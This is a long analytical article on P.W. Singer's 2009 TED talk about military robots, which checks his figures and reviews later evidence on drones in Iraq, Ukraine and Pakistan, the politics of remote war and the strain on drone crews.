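# P.W. Singer's 2009 TED talk on military robots and the future of war

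## The speaker, the book and the course of the talk

*Military robots and the future of war* (2009) is an 18-minute talk by the American defence analyst P.W. Singer. He gave it on 4 February 2009 at TED2009 in Long Beach, California. TED runs conferences where speakers present ideas to a general audience, and it posts the recordings online. Singer said that American forces were already using thousands of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that politics, law and ethics had not kept up. By late April 2024 the recording had 1,793,217 views on TED's site. It already had 1,722,376 by January 2020, according to a copy of the transcript on a site that stopped updating that month. The public radio programme TED Radio Hour revisited the talk in *How Are Screens Changing The Face Of War?* (2015).

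### Singer and *Wired for War*

In 2009 Singer, then 34, directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Lorna Tychostup, who interviewed him that year for the magazine Chronogram, described him as the youngest senior fellow Brookings had ever had. He had recently coordinated the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's presidential campaign.

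He had written two earlier books about fighters who do not fit the usual picture of a soldier: *Corporate Warriors* (2003), on companies that hire out military skills, and *Children at War*, on child soldiers. Academics had doubted both subjects. In *Wired for War* (2009), the book on which he based the TED talk, Singer recalls that one senior professor advised him to quit graduate school and become a screenwriter, and another, at Harvard, told him he was making child soldiers up. He met similar doubts when he turned to robots. A week after TED, in a talk also titled *Wired for War* (2009) at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he said of his proposal that "Not a single foundation wanted anything to do with it," though he did not name the foundations. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), for the blog of another Washington think tank, he added that many people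 had warned him the subject would damage his career. He took a second risk by writing the book in the voice he used with friends, with jokes about films and television next to the scholarly notes. The TED talk has the same voice.

The research took nearly four years. Singer went through twenty years of each American service's professional journals and interviewed, in person, by phone or by e-mail, anyone he thought had an unusual view of the subject. His interviewees included four-star generals, the civilian heads of the army, navy and air force, nineteen-year-old specialists, drone pilots who had never left the United States, robot engineers, science fiction writers and Iraqi insurgents. Some asked not to be named. He used no classified material and covered only machines that were in service or had reached the prototype stage.

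He knew that the result relied heavily on stories, and he defended this by pointing to ethnographers, who collect individual accounts to find a pattern. "One story may be an anecdote, but a collection of them is data," he writes. This defense works better for the book than for the talk, because the book gives readers the whole collection, with references, while the audience in Long Beach heard one or two stories for each point, usually from someone unnamed. In the talk, for instance, a "former Assistant Secretary of Defense for Ronald Reagan" worries that robots will make war look costless. In *Robots at War* (2009), an essay published in the Wilson Quarterly shortly before the conference, Singer names him as Lawrence Korb, a former naval flight officer, and sets out his reasoning at length.

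According to Singer's own page for the book, *Wired for War* was a New York Times bestseller and the Financial Times' non-fiction book of the year, and the US Navy, the US Army and the Royal Air Force put it on their professional reading lists.

### Remote control and autonomy

An unmanned system is a military aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself. Drones are unmanned aircraft. They range from the Raven, which is just over three feet long and which a soldier throws into the air, to the 27-foot Predator, which can carry missiles. Ground robots are unmanned land vehicles.

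Steering and firing are separate matters, and much confusion about military robots comes from mixing them up. In 2009, a Predator's crew did both by remote control. Its pilot and sensor operator worked by satellite from some 7,500 miles away, mostly in Nevada. Under the US Army's plan for its Future Combat Systems programme, as Singer describes it in the Wilson Quarterly, two soldiers would supervise a team of ten ground robots. The robots would move and carry out other tasks with growing independence but would still need a person's permission to fire. Soldiers and engineers call it keeping a human in the loop when a person must approve each use of force. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

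Singer's essay has a long passage on how little the human in the loop may matter when crews defer to a computer. He left this out of the TED talk and never used the phrase there. He called nearly everything he described a "robot", and distinguished armed autonomous systems from the rest only about three minutes before the end. This was a real loss for a short talk, since people were steering most of the machines in his examples. It probably affected the news coverage too. AFP's *Merciless robots will fight future wars* (2009), filed from Long Beach the next day, paraphrased him as warning about "heartless machines" that do the dirty work, though a crew decided on every Predator strike he mentioned.

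### The PackBot story

The talk opens on a road in Iraq, where an insurgent has hidden an improvised explosive device (IED). These homemade bombs were cheap and looked like rubbish or scrap metal, and they had become the leading cause of casualties among American troops and Iraqi civilians. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), an article for the journal The New Atlantis, Singer attributes 40 percent of American troop deaths in Iraq to them. Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams, the military's bomb squads, went out every day to hunt for the devices. Before Iraq, these teams had mostly arrived after the fighting to clear old ammunition, and few commanders thought much of them.

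On this call a soldier, later revealed to be a robot, goes ahead of the team. The bomb explodes when the soldier gets close enough to see the wires, and the others find little left. That night the unit's commander writes a letter to the United States. He describes how hard the unit has taken the loss of its bravest soldier, who had saved the others' lives many times, and apologises for failing to bring that soldier home. He adds the consolation that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother."

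Singer withholds the word "robot" until that line. The soldier was a PackBot, a 42-pound ground robot, and the letter went to its manufacturer, iRobot, outside Boston. A PackBot is about the size of a lawn mower and cost just under $150,000. It runs on four "flippers", small tank treads that also rotate, so it can climb stairs and clamber over rocks. The bomb-disposal model has an arm with a zoom camera and a gripper, which a soldier uses from a safe distance to inspect a bomb and take it apart. The PackBot could drive itself, for example back to its starting point, but soldiers usually drove it.

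iRobot takes its name from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Singer next reminded the audience that the robots in the book begin with chores and go on to life-and-death decisions, and added, "That's a reality we face today." The PackBot in his story had made no such decision. It had gone, most likely under a soldier's control, where a soldier would otherwise have had to go. The story is good evidence for the most ordinary argument in favour of military robots, that they save the lives of the people who use them.

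Singer's story is hard to verify because he gives neither the commander's name nor the date of the explosion, though his printed versions identify the commander as a Navy chief petty officer. According to his book, iRobot displayed the letter among the customer testimonials on its website. The letter was thus advertising by the time the public could read it, but that does not prove anyone embellished it. Robots were lost in this way. An iRobot slide in NDIA's *Partnering for Success*, a presentation for the defence industry, commemorates "PackBot #129", "Killed In Action" in Iraq on 8 April 2004. The joke predates that loss. According to the magazine Strange Horizons, Colonel Bruce Jette told the Associated Press in 2003 that he had no problem writing to iRobot to say "I'm sorry your robot died" and ask for another.

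Singer told or printed the facts around the story at least five times in early 2009, and they shifted as he went.

| Version | IED attacks a month in 2006 | $50,000 bounty on EOD soldiers | Work of an EOD team | Distance needed from the blast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | nearly 2,500 | "rumored" | more than 600 calls in a tour | 50 yards to escape death, up to half a mile to escape injury |
| Wilson Quarterly | about 2,500 | "rumored" | more than 600 calls in a tour | as in the book |
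| The New Atlantis | nearly 2,000 | "rumored" | more than 600 calls in a tour | none given |
| TED | more than 2,500 | stated as fact | about 600 calls a year | 50 yards to escape either |
| Carnegie Council | more than 2,500 | stated as fact | about two calls a day | 50 yards to escape either |

Nearly every change Singer made between the printed versions and the talk makes the story simpler or more certain. The clearest case is the bounty, where he drops a single word and so presents hearsay about the enemy as fact. His printed figure of about two bombs a day fits a tour of about ten months, but over the full year he gave at TED it would mean 730 bombs from 600 calls. The monthly number of attacks differs by about a fifth between the printed versions, and Singer doesn't explain the difference anywhere, though his point about IEDs holds with either number. The figures in the talk are best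 treated as rounded from memory, and the printed versions are the better source for his exact claims.

### From the photographs to the closing question

After the story, Singer showed photographs of machines that were already in use or at the prototype stage. He gave totals of 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots, and said that far more, and far more powerful ones, were coming. He compared the change to the invention of the atomic bomb and thought it might be bigger. He argued that earlier inventions such as the machine gun let people shoot faster or farther, while robots also change who does the fighting, ending humans' 5,000-year monopoly on war.

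The rest of the talk covers what he called the ripple effects. He said the United States was ahead but could not count on staying there, because 43 other countries were working on military robots, including Russia, China, Pakistan and Iran. He reminded the audience that the British and French had invented the tank but the Germans had worked out how to use it. He wondered what it would mean to fight with "soldiers whose hardware is made in China and software is written in India".

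Singer said that individuals and armed groups could use military robots as well as states. A hobbyist could build an equivalent of the Raven drone for about a thousand dollars, he said, and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had already flown four drones against Israel. He expected the technology to strengthen individuals against governments and to expand terrorism.

He turned next to domestic politics. The United States no longer drafted soldiers, declared war or sold war bonds, and if machines replaced soldiers, the last barriers to starting a war might fall. Drone footage of combat, which soldiers called "war porn", was filling YouTube, and the public could watch more of a war while experiencing less of it. Abroad, the machines made a different impression from the one the US government intended. A Bush administration official told Singer that American technology frightened people, but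 a news editor in Lebanon, talking to him while a drone flew overhead, called it the weapon of cowards.

Singer called the new kind of fighter a "cubicle warrior", someone who attacks by remote control from a base in their own country and then drives home to their family. He thought these fighters were under severe strain, and he worried that distance might make war crimes easier to commit. He then discussed accidents, including a fatal malfunction of an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa, and "unmanned slaughter", his phrase for cases such as three Predator strikes that had supposedly hit Osama bin Laden but had not.

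Singer turned to autonomous weapons only at this point. He had found four Pentagon projects on aspects of them. He said a robot would commit no crime out of rage, but it would also see no difference between a grandmother in a wheelchair and a tank. He asked how the laws of war could catch up with such machines, but did not propose an answer. These laws are the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought and oblige soldiers to tell combatants from civilians.

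Singer closed by urging the audience not to dismiss what he had described because it sounded like science fiction, and not to wait until the harm was done, as an earlier generation had with atomic weapons. The only objection he included came from a Pentagon robot scientist, who saw no real ethical problem unless a machine "kills the wrong people repeatedly", which would be "just a product recall issue". Singer played this for a laugh. He left out the more serious objection that careful commanders and existing law could handle remote-controlled weapons as they handle aircraft.

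The Carnegie Council version follows the same order and often uses the same words, but Singer also took questions from the audience, and his answers were more balanced. He said that drones could be used to watch a village for days and learn its habits, much as a policeman learns a beat, and that they could strike in parts of Pakistan where American troops could not go without many deaths. At TED, he said little about the benefits of military robots beyond the opening story.

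In the last minute of the talk, Singer moves from the Terminator, a film robot that can be hero or villain, to human beings, who in his view build these machines largely out of a drive to destroy each other. He ends by asking whether it is our machines or we ourselves who are "wired for war". He leaves the question open, although his remark about the drive to destroy comes close to answering it. He was more direct four years later, telling the journalist Matthew Power in *Drones, war, science fiction, cybercrime* (2013) that the means of war, the people who fight it and the places they fight from were all changing, but "the fundamental whys remain the same".

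## How fast drones and ground robots spread

Singer said American forces went into Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and he compared this with totals of 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots. Both totals also appear in his printed work, where they have a narrower meaning than the audience probably assumed.

### Ground robots in Iraq

Singer's Wilson Quarterly essay gives the intermediate figures. The invasion force had no ground robots. There were 150 in Iraq by the end of 2004 and 2,400 by the end of 2005, and the number more than doubled the next year. He writes that the total "was projected to reach as high as 12,000" by the end of 2008. His New Atlantis article presents this upper estimate as a count, "about 12,000", and at TED he dropped the "about". He may have found confirmation in the meantime, but he cites none in any of these versions.

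The starting figure of zero counts only the ground robots sent with the 2003 invasion. The Pentagon already owned some, including PackBots that soldiers had used to search caves in Afghanistan. Growth afterwards was still very fast, sixteenfold in 2005 alone.

The 12,000 ground robots included some 22 models. Nearly 2,000 were Talons, tracked robots a little bigger than the PackBot, and their maker, Foster-Miller, was building 50 to 60 a month. One of the most common models was the MARCBOT, which looks like a toy truck with a camera on a mast. It cost $5,000, and soldiers used it to look under cars and around corners. Few ground robots were armed. Foster-Miller had built a version of the Talon with a gun mount, and one unit had improvised by strapping mines to its MARCBOTs. At TED, though, Singer followed the figure of 12,000 with a joke that "killer application" now had a new meaning, which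 invited the audience to imagine that all 12,000 were armed.

### What the 5,300 drones were

Singer's two drone figures measure different things. The "handful" were the drones used in the 2003 invasion, when a single one supported all of V Corps, the main US Army combat force. The 5,300 were all the drones the American military owned worldwide. He told the Carnegie Council that they were "in the inventory", but when an audience member then asked about "the 5,300 drones in Afghanistan", Singer did not correct the mistake. He had encouraged it himself a week before TED, when he spoke of "5,300 in the air already" in *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, an interview with Harper's Magazine (Singer, 2009).

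Singer gave better evidence of growth in his articles and in a later interview, *The Future of Weapons*, where he updated his totals. Each row of this table compares figures that measure the same thing.

| Machines | Earlier number | Later number | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots in Iraq | 150 (end of 2004) | 2,400 (end of 2005) | 16-fold in a year |
| Ground robots in Iraq | 2,400 (end of 2005) | up to 12,000 (end of 2008, projected) | up to 5-fold in three years |
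| Ravens in service | 25 (start of the Iraq war) | 800 (two years later) | 32-fold |
| Predators | fewer than 10 (2001) | about 180 (2007) | more than 18-fold |
| All US drones | 5,331 (2008) | more than 7,000 (2012) | about a third in four years |

The expansion was real, and Singer could have shown it without the mismatched comparison. But most of the drones were small. The 180 Predators made up only about 3 percent of the inventory. Of the 7,494 American drones the Congressional Research Service counted in early 2012, 5,346 were Ravens, which weigh four pounds and carry only cameras. Singer notes in The New Atlantis that the military had almost twice as many drones as manned fighter planes, but this comparison means little because it counts a Raven as the equal of a jet.

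Even the Predators spent most of their time on surveillance. Between June 2005 and June 2006 they flew 2,073 missions and took part in 242 raids. Officers asked for about 300 hours of Predator video a day and got a little over 100. The Predator was the drone most people pictured in 2009, but it was scarce.

### A billion times more computing power

Singer argued that the number of machines understated the change, because future robots would be far more capable than current ones. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip, and roughly its computing power, doubles about every two years. If the trend held for around 25 years, Singer said at TED, robots would be "close to a billion times more powerful in their computing than today". A week later he told the Carnegie Council that he meant this literally, and that they should take the power of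 an iPhone and multiply it by a billion.

Singer's figure of a billionfold increase in computing power over 25 years is more than 170,000 times too high by the rule he was using. At one doubling every two years, 25 years allow 12.5 doublings, which multiply computing power by about 5,800. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, or 60 years at that pace. To reach it in 25 years, computing power would have to double every ten months.

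Singer repeated the claim of a billionfold increase in 25 years in an ABC News interview, which Brookings excerpted as *Rise of the Machines*. He gave the doubling time as about 18 months, but doubling at that rate would produce about a 104,000-fold increase over that period.

Singer's broader argument still holds after the correction, because it requires only that robots improve quickly, and machines with 5,800 times the computing power would still be very different from the PackBot. But the inflated number made science fiction seem much closer than Moore's law could justify. It also drew attention to processors, when the drones that later transformed the war in Ukraine owed at least as much to cheap, mass-produced parts from the consumer electronics industry.

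### Other countries and armed groups

Singer's evidence that the American lead would not last was his count of 43 other countries working on military robots. The Wilson Quarterly essay gives 42. Singer never says what "working on" means, so a country with one laboratory project could count the same as Israel, which had used drones successfully in war since the 1980s. In a 2012 interview with The Atlantic, excerpted by Brookings as *The Future of Weapons*, he said that more than 50 countries besides the United States were using military robots, which is a stronger claim than working on them.

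The history in The New Atlantis supports Singer better than the count does, because it shows that the United States was itself catching up less than twenty years before the talk. In 1979 the US Army began a drone programme called Aquila, planning to spend $560 million on 780 aircraft. It kept adding requirements, such as night vision and protection against ground fire, until the drone was too heavy and too easy to hit. By 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes. In the 1991 Gulf War the only notable American success with drones was the Pioneer, which the Navy had bought secondhand from Israel.

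Later events support Singer on this. He named Iran among the countries to watch, and since 2022 Russia has fired large numbers of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities. In December 2025 the US military announced that its forces in the Middle East had a squadron of attack drones modelled on the Shahed. His question about soldiers "whose hardware is made in China" has also become practical, because both Russia and Ukraine have depended heavily on Chinese drone parts.

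Singer based his claim about groups and individuals on how easy drones are to make. Building one does not take the huge industry needed for an aircraft carrier or an atomic bomb. His main example at TED was Hezbollah's four drones in the 2006 war with Israel. At the Carnegie Council he added that insurgents had captured an American ground robot and sent it back as a moving bomb, and that a private military company had offered to rent a drone to college students raising money for Darfur.

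Hezbollah was an awkward example because its drones came from Iran. States have long armed their allies, and this case is little evidence of what people could do with hobby parts. The Islamic State later provided better evidence during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, when it dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from drones of a kind anyone could buy. Hamas used small drones against Israeli border posts in its attack of 7 October 2023. The Houthis in Yemen, who have attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones since late 2023, are, like Hezbollah, an Iranian ally with Iranian designs. Groups have acquired drones both from sponsors and from shops, as Singer expected.

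It is harder to accept Singer's further claim that the technology would strengthen individuals against governments. Armed groups can now do things they couldn't in 2009, but governments have bought far more drones.

### The forecasts and the record

The forecast Singer stressed most came from an Air Force lieutenant general. Looking at the growth in drones, the general had called it "not unreasonable to postulate future conflicts involving tens of thousands". At TED, Singer extended the forecast to robots in general and said it would come true "very soon". This was not a bold prediction by then, since his own totals for drones and ground robots already added up to more than 17,000.

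American growth slowed soon afterwards. In the 2012 interview excerpted by Brookings, Singer put the number of drones at more than 7,000 and the number of ground robots at "more than 12,000", the same figure he had given for ground robots three and a half years earlier. Either the Pentagon had nearly stopped adding ground robots, or he had not updated the figure.

The most expensive plan in his essays failed almost at once. The US Army's $230 billion Future Combat Systems programme was supposed to produce reorganised brigades by 2015, each with 330 unmanned vehicles, 300 manned ones and more than 100 drones. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced in April 2009 that he would cancel its new manned vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the programme that summer. Gates objected that the designers had traded armour for better information about the enemy, which made little sense after years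 of roadside bombs. Singer did not mention the programme at TED, but both essays used it to show where the Army was going.

In 2000 Senator John Warner had Congress write two targets into the Pentagon's budget, and the Pentagon missed both. A third of the aircraft designed to strike behind enemy lines had to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles had to be driverless by 2015.

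Two other forecasts in Singer's essay had dates that have now passed. In 2005 the Joint Forces Command, a US headquarters that worked on future ways of fighting, suggested in its report *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop* that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. In a 2004 survey by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, officers expected, on average, that humanoid robots would begin to serve as infantry in 2025, and scientists said 2020.

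By 2025 unmanned systems were normal on the battlefield in Ukraine, but people still steered most of them, and neither army had humanoid infantry. The officers were more accurate about the order in which robots would take over jobs. They were roughly right that mine clearance would come first, followed by reconnaissance, spotting for artillery, carrying supplies and then infantry combat.

### Ukraine and the new American command

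The number of drones and robots in the war in Ukraine went far beyond "tens of thousands". The Ukrainian defence ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, after buying more than 1.5 million in 2024. These are small drones that a pilot steers through video goggles, usually straight into the target. The ministry also planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025, more than the total Singer gave for the American force in Iraq.

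A first-person-view drone usually flies once, so Ukraine's purchases are more like an army's orders for shells than an inventory of aircraft. Dividing 4.5 million by 5,331 would therefore repeat the mistake Singer made with the "handful". Ukraine had far fewer than 4.5 million drones on a given day, but even a small fraction of that year's purchases would exceed the general's forecast.

Singer liked to call the robots of 2009 the Model T Fords of their kind. He explained in his essays that Ford sold 239 Model Ts in 1908 and more than a million a decade later. American drone production saw no comparable growth in the following years, and the United States is now trying to catch up with Ukraine's production. In November 2025 the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. It was then acquiring about 50,000 a year.

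The Pentagon is changing its organisation too. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to bring the military's drone operations together. It would be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026), which would put drones on the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or in space. It will cover robotic systems across all the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

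In March 2002, American commanders planning flights over southern Iraq gave the Predator its own block of airspace and kept other aircraft out. A general recalled of the Predator crews that it was "almost like nobody wanted to talk to them". As Singer remarked about the tank, an army that has a new machine still has to work out how to organise itself around it. The United States is attempting to do this with drones more than seventeen years after his talk.

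### Whether it was a revolution

Singer suggested at TED that military robots might matter more than the atomic bomb, but he ranked them lower elsewhere. A 2009 review in American Scientist quotes the premise of his book, that robotics is "the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb", which does not place robots above the bomb. In the Wilson Quarterly, Singer suggested that the best parallel might be the First World War, when armies and navies adopted growing numbers of tanks, aeroplanes and submarines. He wrote that those inventions "didn't really change the fundamentals of war".

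Readers responded to the essay in the next issue of The Wilson Quarterly, *Decline or Renewal?* (2009). William Waddell, who directed a group at the US Army War College, agreed that a revolution was coming and thought it could be more radical than earlier ones, because machines might take over decisions about life and death. He complained that Singer had ignored the spread of the technology to any nation or group that could afford it. This was a fair criticism of the essay, but Singer had spent several minutes on the subject in his TED talk.

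Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, objected to a "hint of technological determinism", the idea that technology develops along a fixed path and takes society with it, though he did not dispute the size of the change. He saw "nothing inevitable about robotic warfare" and thought people would decide whether to use robots for good or ill. Future Combat Systems gives his view some support, since a defence secretary stopped the largest robot programme of its day with a budget decision. The war in Ukraine gives it less, because once one side was using cheap drones by the thousand, the other had little choice but to use them too.

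The journalist David Axe, author of *War Bots* (2008), wrote the letter that most directly challenged the idea of a revolution. He said that drones had changed the work of some people in air warfare, but that robots had done "very little to change the ageless experience of close combat", and that a young infantryman with a rifle was still any army's most powerful weapon. This described 2009 more accurately than the talk did. It is now outdated, because by 2025 Ukrainian officials were attributing most battlefield casualties to drones, and infantry on both sides had to move in very small groups to avoid being seen. The change came mainly from small aircraft rather than the ground robots Axe was considering.

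Singer's later comparisons were milder. He told an audience at the Naval Postgraduate School that the revolution was still in its "horseless carriage phase". In a 2013 interview with the TED Blog, which Brookings excerpted as *Drones, Warfare, Science Fiction and Cybercrime* (2013), he said that drones had gone from abnormal to "the new normal". He compared them to aeroplanes, saying that tens of thousands had flown in the First World War before civilians thought of using one to move cargo in 1919.

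Drones are more like the aeroplane than the atomic bomb. They have changed how soldiers move, hide and die in Ukraine, much as aircraft and machine guns did a century earlier. The atomic bomb affected which wars governments were willing to fight, and it still does. Fear of a nuclear war with Russia is one of the main reasons NATO countries have kept their troops out of the fighting in Ukraine, and the use of millions of drones there has not changed that.

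## Effects on politics and soldiers, and accidents

Singer thought robots, too, would affect which wars governments were willing to fight. He started from an idea he traced to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), that democracies are slow to go to war because voters bear the burden. In the *Wilson Quarterly*, he described how Americans came to bear less and less of it.

### Whether robots make war easier to start

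About 11 percent of Americans served in the armed forces in the Second World War. Since the draft ended in 1973, most families no longer have to ask whether a war would put one of their own in danger. Congress last declared war in 1942, not 1941 as Singer writes. Citizens no longer buy war bonds, and after September 2001 the government cut taxes instead of raising them. The last restraint on going to war was the danger to volunteer soldiers, which their families and communities still felt. Singer warned at TED that machines might remove that restraint too.

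Singer quoted Lawrence Korb, a former Reagan official, who expected voters to support force more readily if they thought they would lose nothing by it. Korb also expected leaders, especially inexperienced ones, to begin to think of war as easy and forget that the enemy adapts. He predicted "more Kosovos and less Iraqs", meaning more punishment from the air, like NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, and fewer invasions. Singer doubted that there would be fewer invasions. The hope of an easy war had helped to draw the United States into Iraq, so he thought robots might also lead to more wars like that one.

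Singer's evidence was that nearly everyone he interviewed agreed that robots would make war more likely. At the Carnegie Council, he mentioned that a human rights activist trying to close the Guantánamo prison and a special operations soldier whose job was to fill it agreed on this. This agreement shows how common the worry was, but the interviewees were making predictions, as Singer was.

Kosovo is an awkward example for the argument. NATO bombed for 78 days without armed drones and lost nobody to enemy fire. In 1998 the United States had attacked targets in Sudan and Afghanistan with cruise missiles, which put no crew at risk. Presidents could already fight from a safe distance, so it is unclear how much drones add to that ability.

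In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested how using drones affects voters' support for an attack. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and randomly gave each one of twelve invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. Each story paired drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops with one of four aims: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, or saving a government from overthrow. Because the stories were assigned at random, any difference in support between the groups should come from the stories themselves.

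Drones had more support than ground troops for all four aims, and more than piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. The differences were small. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public toward supporting a war but would not make an unpopular war popular, and they called Singer's predictions "probably too strong".

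Even this small effect may come partly from readers' assumptions. Someone who reads that a president chose drones may imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about troops, perhaps one unusually dangerous for soldiers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three experiments that removed this clue by telling participants that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather. Support was then the same for both.

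These experiments deal with voters, but Korb was at least as worried about leaders. The most relevant case is the American bombing of Libya in 2011, as part of a wider campaign. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to obtain Congress's approval for hostilities. When the 60 days ran out in May, American forces were still taking part in the bombing. The Obama administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because American casualties were so unlikely. Armed drones were flying over Libya by then, but piloted aircraft and cruise missiles had begun the campaign in March, so drones did more to prolong the war than to start it. A former general had warned Singer of this effect, saying that with fewer casualties the public is less upset and leaders take longer to correct a mistake.

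UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, still writes only that armed drones "may" lower the political threshold for using force.

Drones may also keep a crisis from growing, a possibility Singer did not raise. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran war games in which national security professionals responded after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. Some groups lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with a crew, in an otherwise identical scenario. The games supported his prediction that officials would retaliate less after losing a drone, and so did a survey experiment with military officers. He reasons that losing a drone makes officials less angry and gives them less cause to weaken the enemy's forces.

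Two real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The United States came closer to retaliating for a lost drone. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying afterwards, "We had nobody in the drone." Lin-Greenberg accepts that governments will use drones more often than piloted aircraft. If he is right about that and about the restraint, there will be more small clashes and fewer large ones, which is close to what Korb predicted.

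### Combat video

In his TED talk, Singer said that YouTube already had several thousand clips of combat in Iraq, most of them from drones. In his essay, he gave a more precise count, more than 7,000 by the middle of 2007, but said only that drones and other unmanned sensors had recorded "much" of the footage. Soldiers and insurgents also filmed a great deal with ordinary cameras.

His main example was a clip someone had e-mailed him of a Predator strike throwing bodies into the air, set to the pop song "I Just Want to Fly". He compared such clips to basketball highlights, which show the dunks but not the strategy or what a seven-foot player is like up close. The essay adds that American websites usually banned clips in which the victim might be an American. A student told Singer he watched the other clips to see whether the machines were as "sick" as the robots in *Transformers*.

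This is what Singer meant by being able to "watch more but experience less". He had no evidence that people who watched the clips cared less about the war or supported it more, though the idea sounds plausible. YouTube let many more people watch, but American civilians had taken picnics to watch battles in the Civil War, as an audience member at the Carnegie Council pointed out.

Singer also told the Carnegie Council that live video drew commanders into decisions that belonged to junior officers. One four-star general watched two hours of Predator footage of a single compound before deciding to strike it, then chose the size of the bomb, which is a captain's job. The general thought he was taking responsibility, but Singer objected that no captain could do the general's job in the meantime.

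Singer told the same audience that recorded video can also serve as evidence. A Predator had filmed insurgents firing mortars and driving away in a pickup truck. When an American patrol stopped them five miles away, they said the soldiers had the wrong men, but they confessed after interrogators showed them the footage. In Ukraine, drone video has since become evidence against the side flying the drones. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. It had examined more than 300 publicly available videos of attacks, many from Telegram channels. Because drone pilots follow people through the camera, such footage helps to show that they knew who their targets were.

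### How drones look from the ground

Singer argued that military robots could send the wrong message. He contrasted the Bush administration official, who was sure that American technology frightened people, with the Lebanese editor, who saw it as cowardly. The editor concluded that his side would only have to kill a few Israeli or American soldiers to win. At the Carnegie Council, Singer also cited a Pentagon analyst who complained that drones made the United States look like the Empire in *Star Wars*. In an interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, he mentioned a hit song in Pakistan about Americans who see Pakistanis as insects.

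Better evidence has since come from Pakistan's tribal areas, where the CIA carried out most of its drone strikes. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 residents by the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, more than three-quarters opposed the strikes, and only 16 percent thought they accurately hit militants. In 2012 researchers from the law schools of Stanford and New York University published interviews with people who were afraid to attend funerals or send their children to school. The technology did frighten people, as the official said, but many of them were not the enemy.

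The political scientist Aqil Shah reported different findings in 2018. Most of the 167 people from North Waziristan he interviewed supported the strikes, and he found no evidence that drones were driving locals to join militant groups. Neither his interviews nor the law schools' used a random sample, and a Pakistani organisation that represented victims had helped the law schools find many of their witnesses. The 2010 survey is therefore the best guide to general opinion. But it measured opposition to drone strikes, and a person can oppose them without thinking the pilots cowards, so it is unknown how many people shared the editor's contempt.

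### The strain on drone crews

Singer said at TED and at the Carnegie Council that drone pilots had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than many units in Iraq, but he named no study. When Democracy Now! asked him about it, he gave reasons the job might be hard but no rate of PTSD. He cited the commander of a drone squadron, who had found leading one from home harder than leading a squadron in the Middle East. Singer said crews watched Americans die and could do nothing. They worked around the clock, then went home to a spouse who wanted to know why they were late for a parents' meeting. Many were reluctant to say they were suffering more than troops in the field.

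In 2013, the armed forces' medical surveillance journal published a proper comparison, in which Jean Otto and Bryant Webber examined the health records of 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental health problems on record, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems. Records probably miss cases in both groups, because a pilot who reports symptoms may lose permission to fly.

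However, Singer had compared drone pilots with units in Iraq, and surveys by the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues come closer to testing that comparison. In a survey they published in 2014, 4.3 percent of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. They gave the usual range for troops returning from deployment as 10 to 18 percent. A further survey in 2019 found a rate of about 6 percent among drone operators. Singer was probably wrong about PTSD, but he was right that the crews were under strain. In an earlier Air Force survey, nearly half the Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, which they blamed mainly on long hours, changing shifts and a shortage of staff.

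Immediately after the claim about PTSD, Singer told the audience that distance might make war crimes easier to contemplate, and quoted a young pilot who said that killing enemy troops from afar was "like a video game". The two claims are in tension, since killing that feels like a game seems unlikely to cause trauma, though they may be true of different people. His longer argument in The New Atlantis relies on the Army psychologist Dave Grossman, whose book *On Killing* (1995) held that soldiers kill more easily at a distance. A Predator crew is physically far from its target, but it can watch a man for days and then see what the missile does to him, which few bomber crews could. In the 2019 survey, operators who had seen civilians die, or felt responsible for their deaths, were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD.

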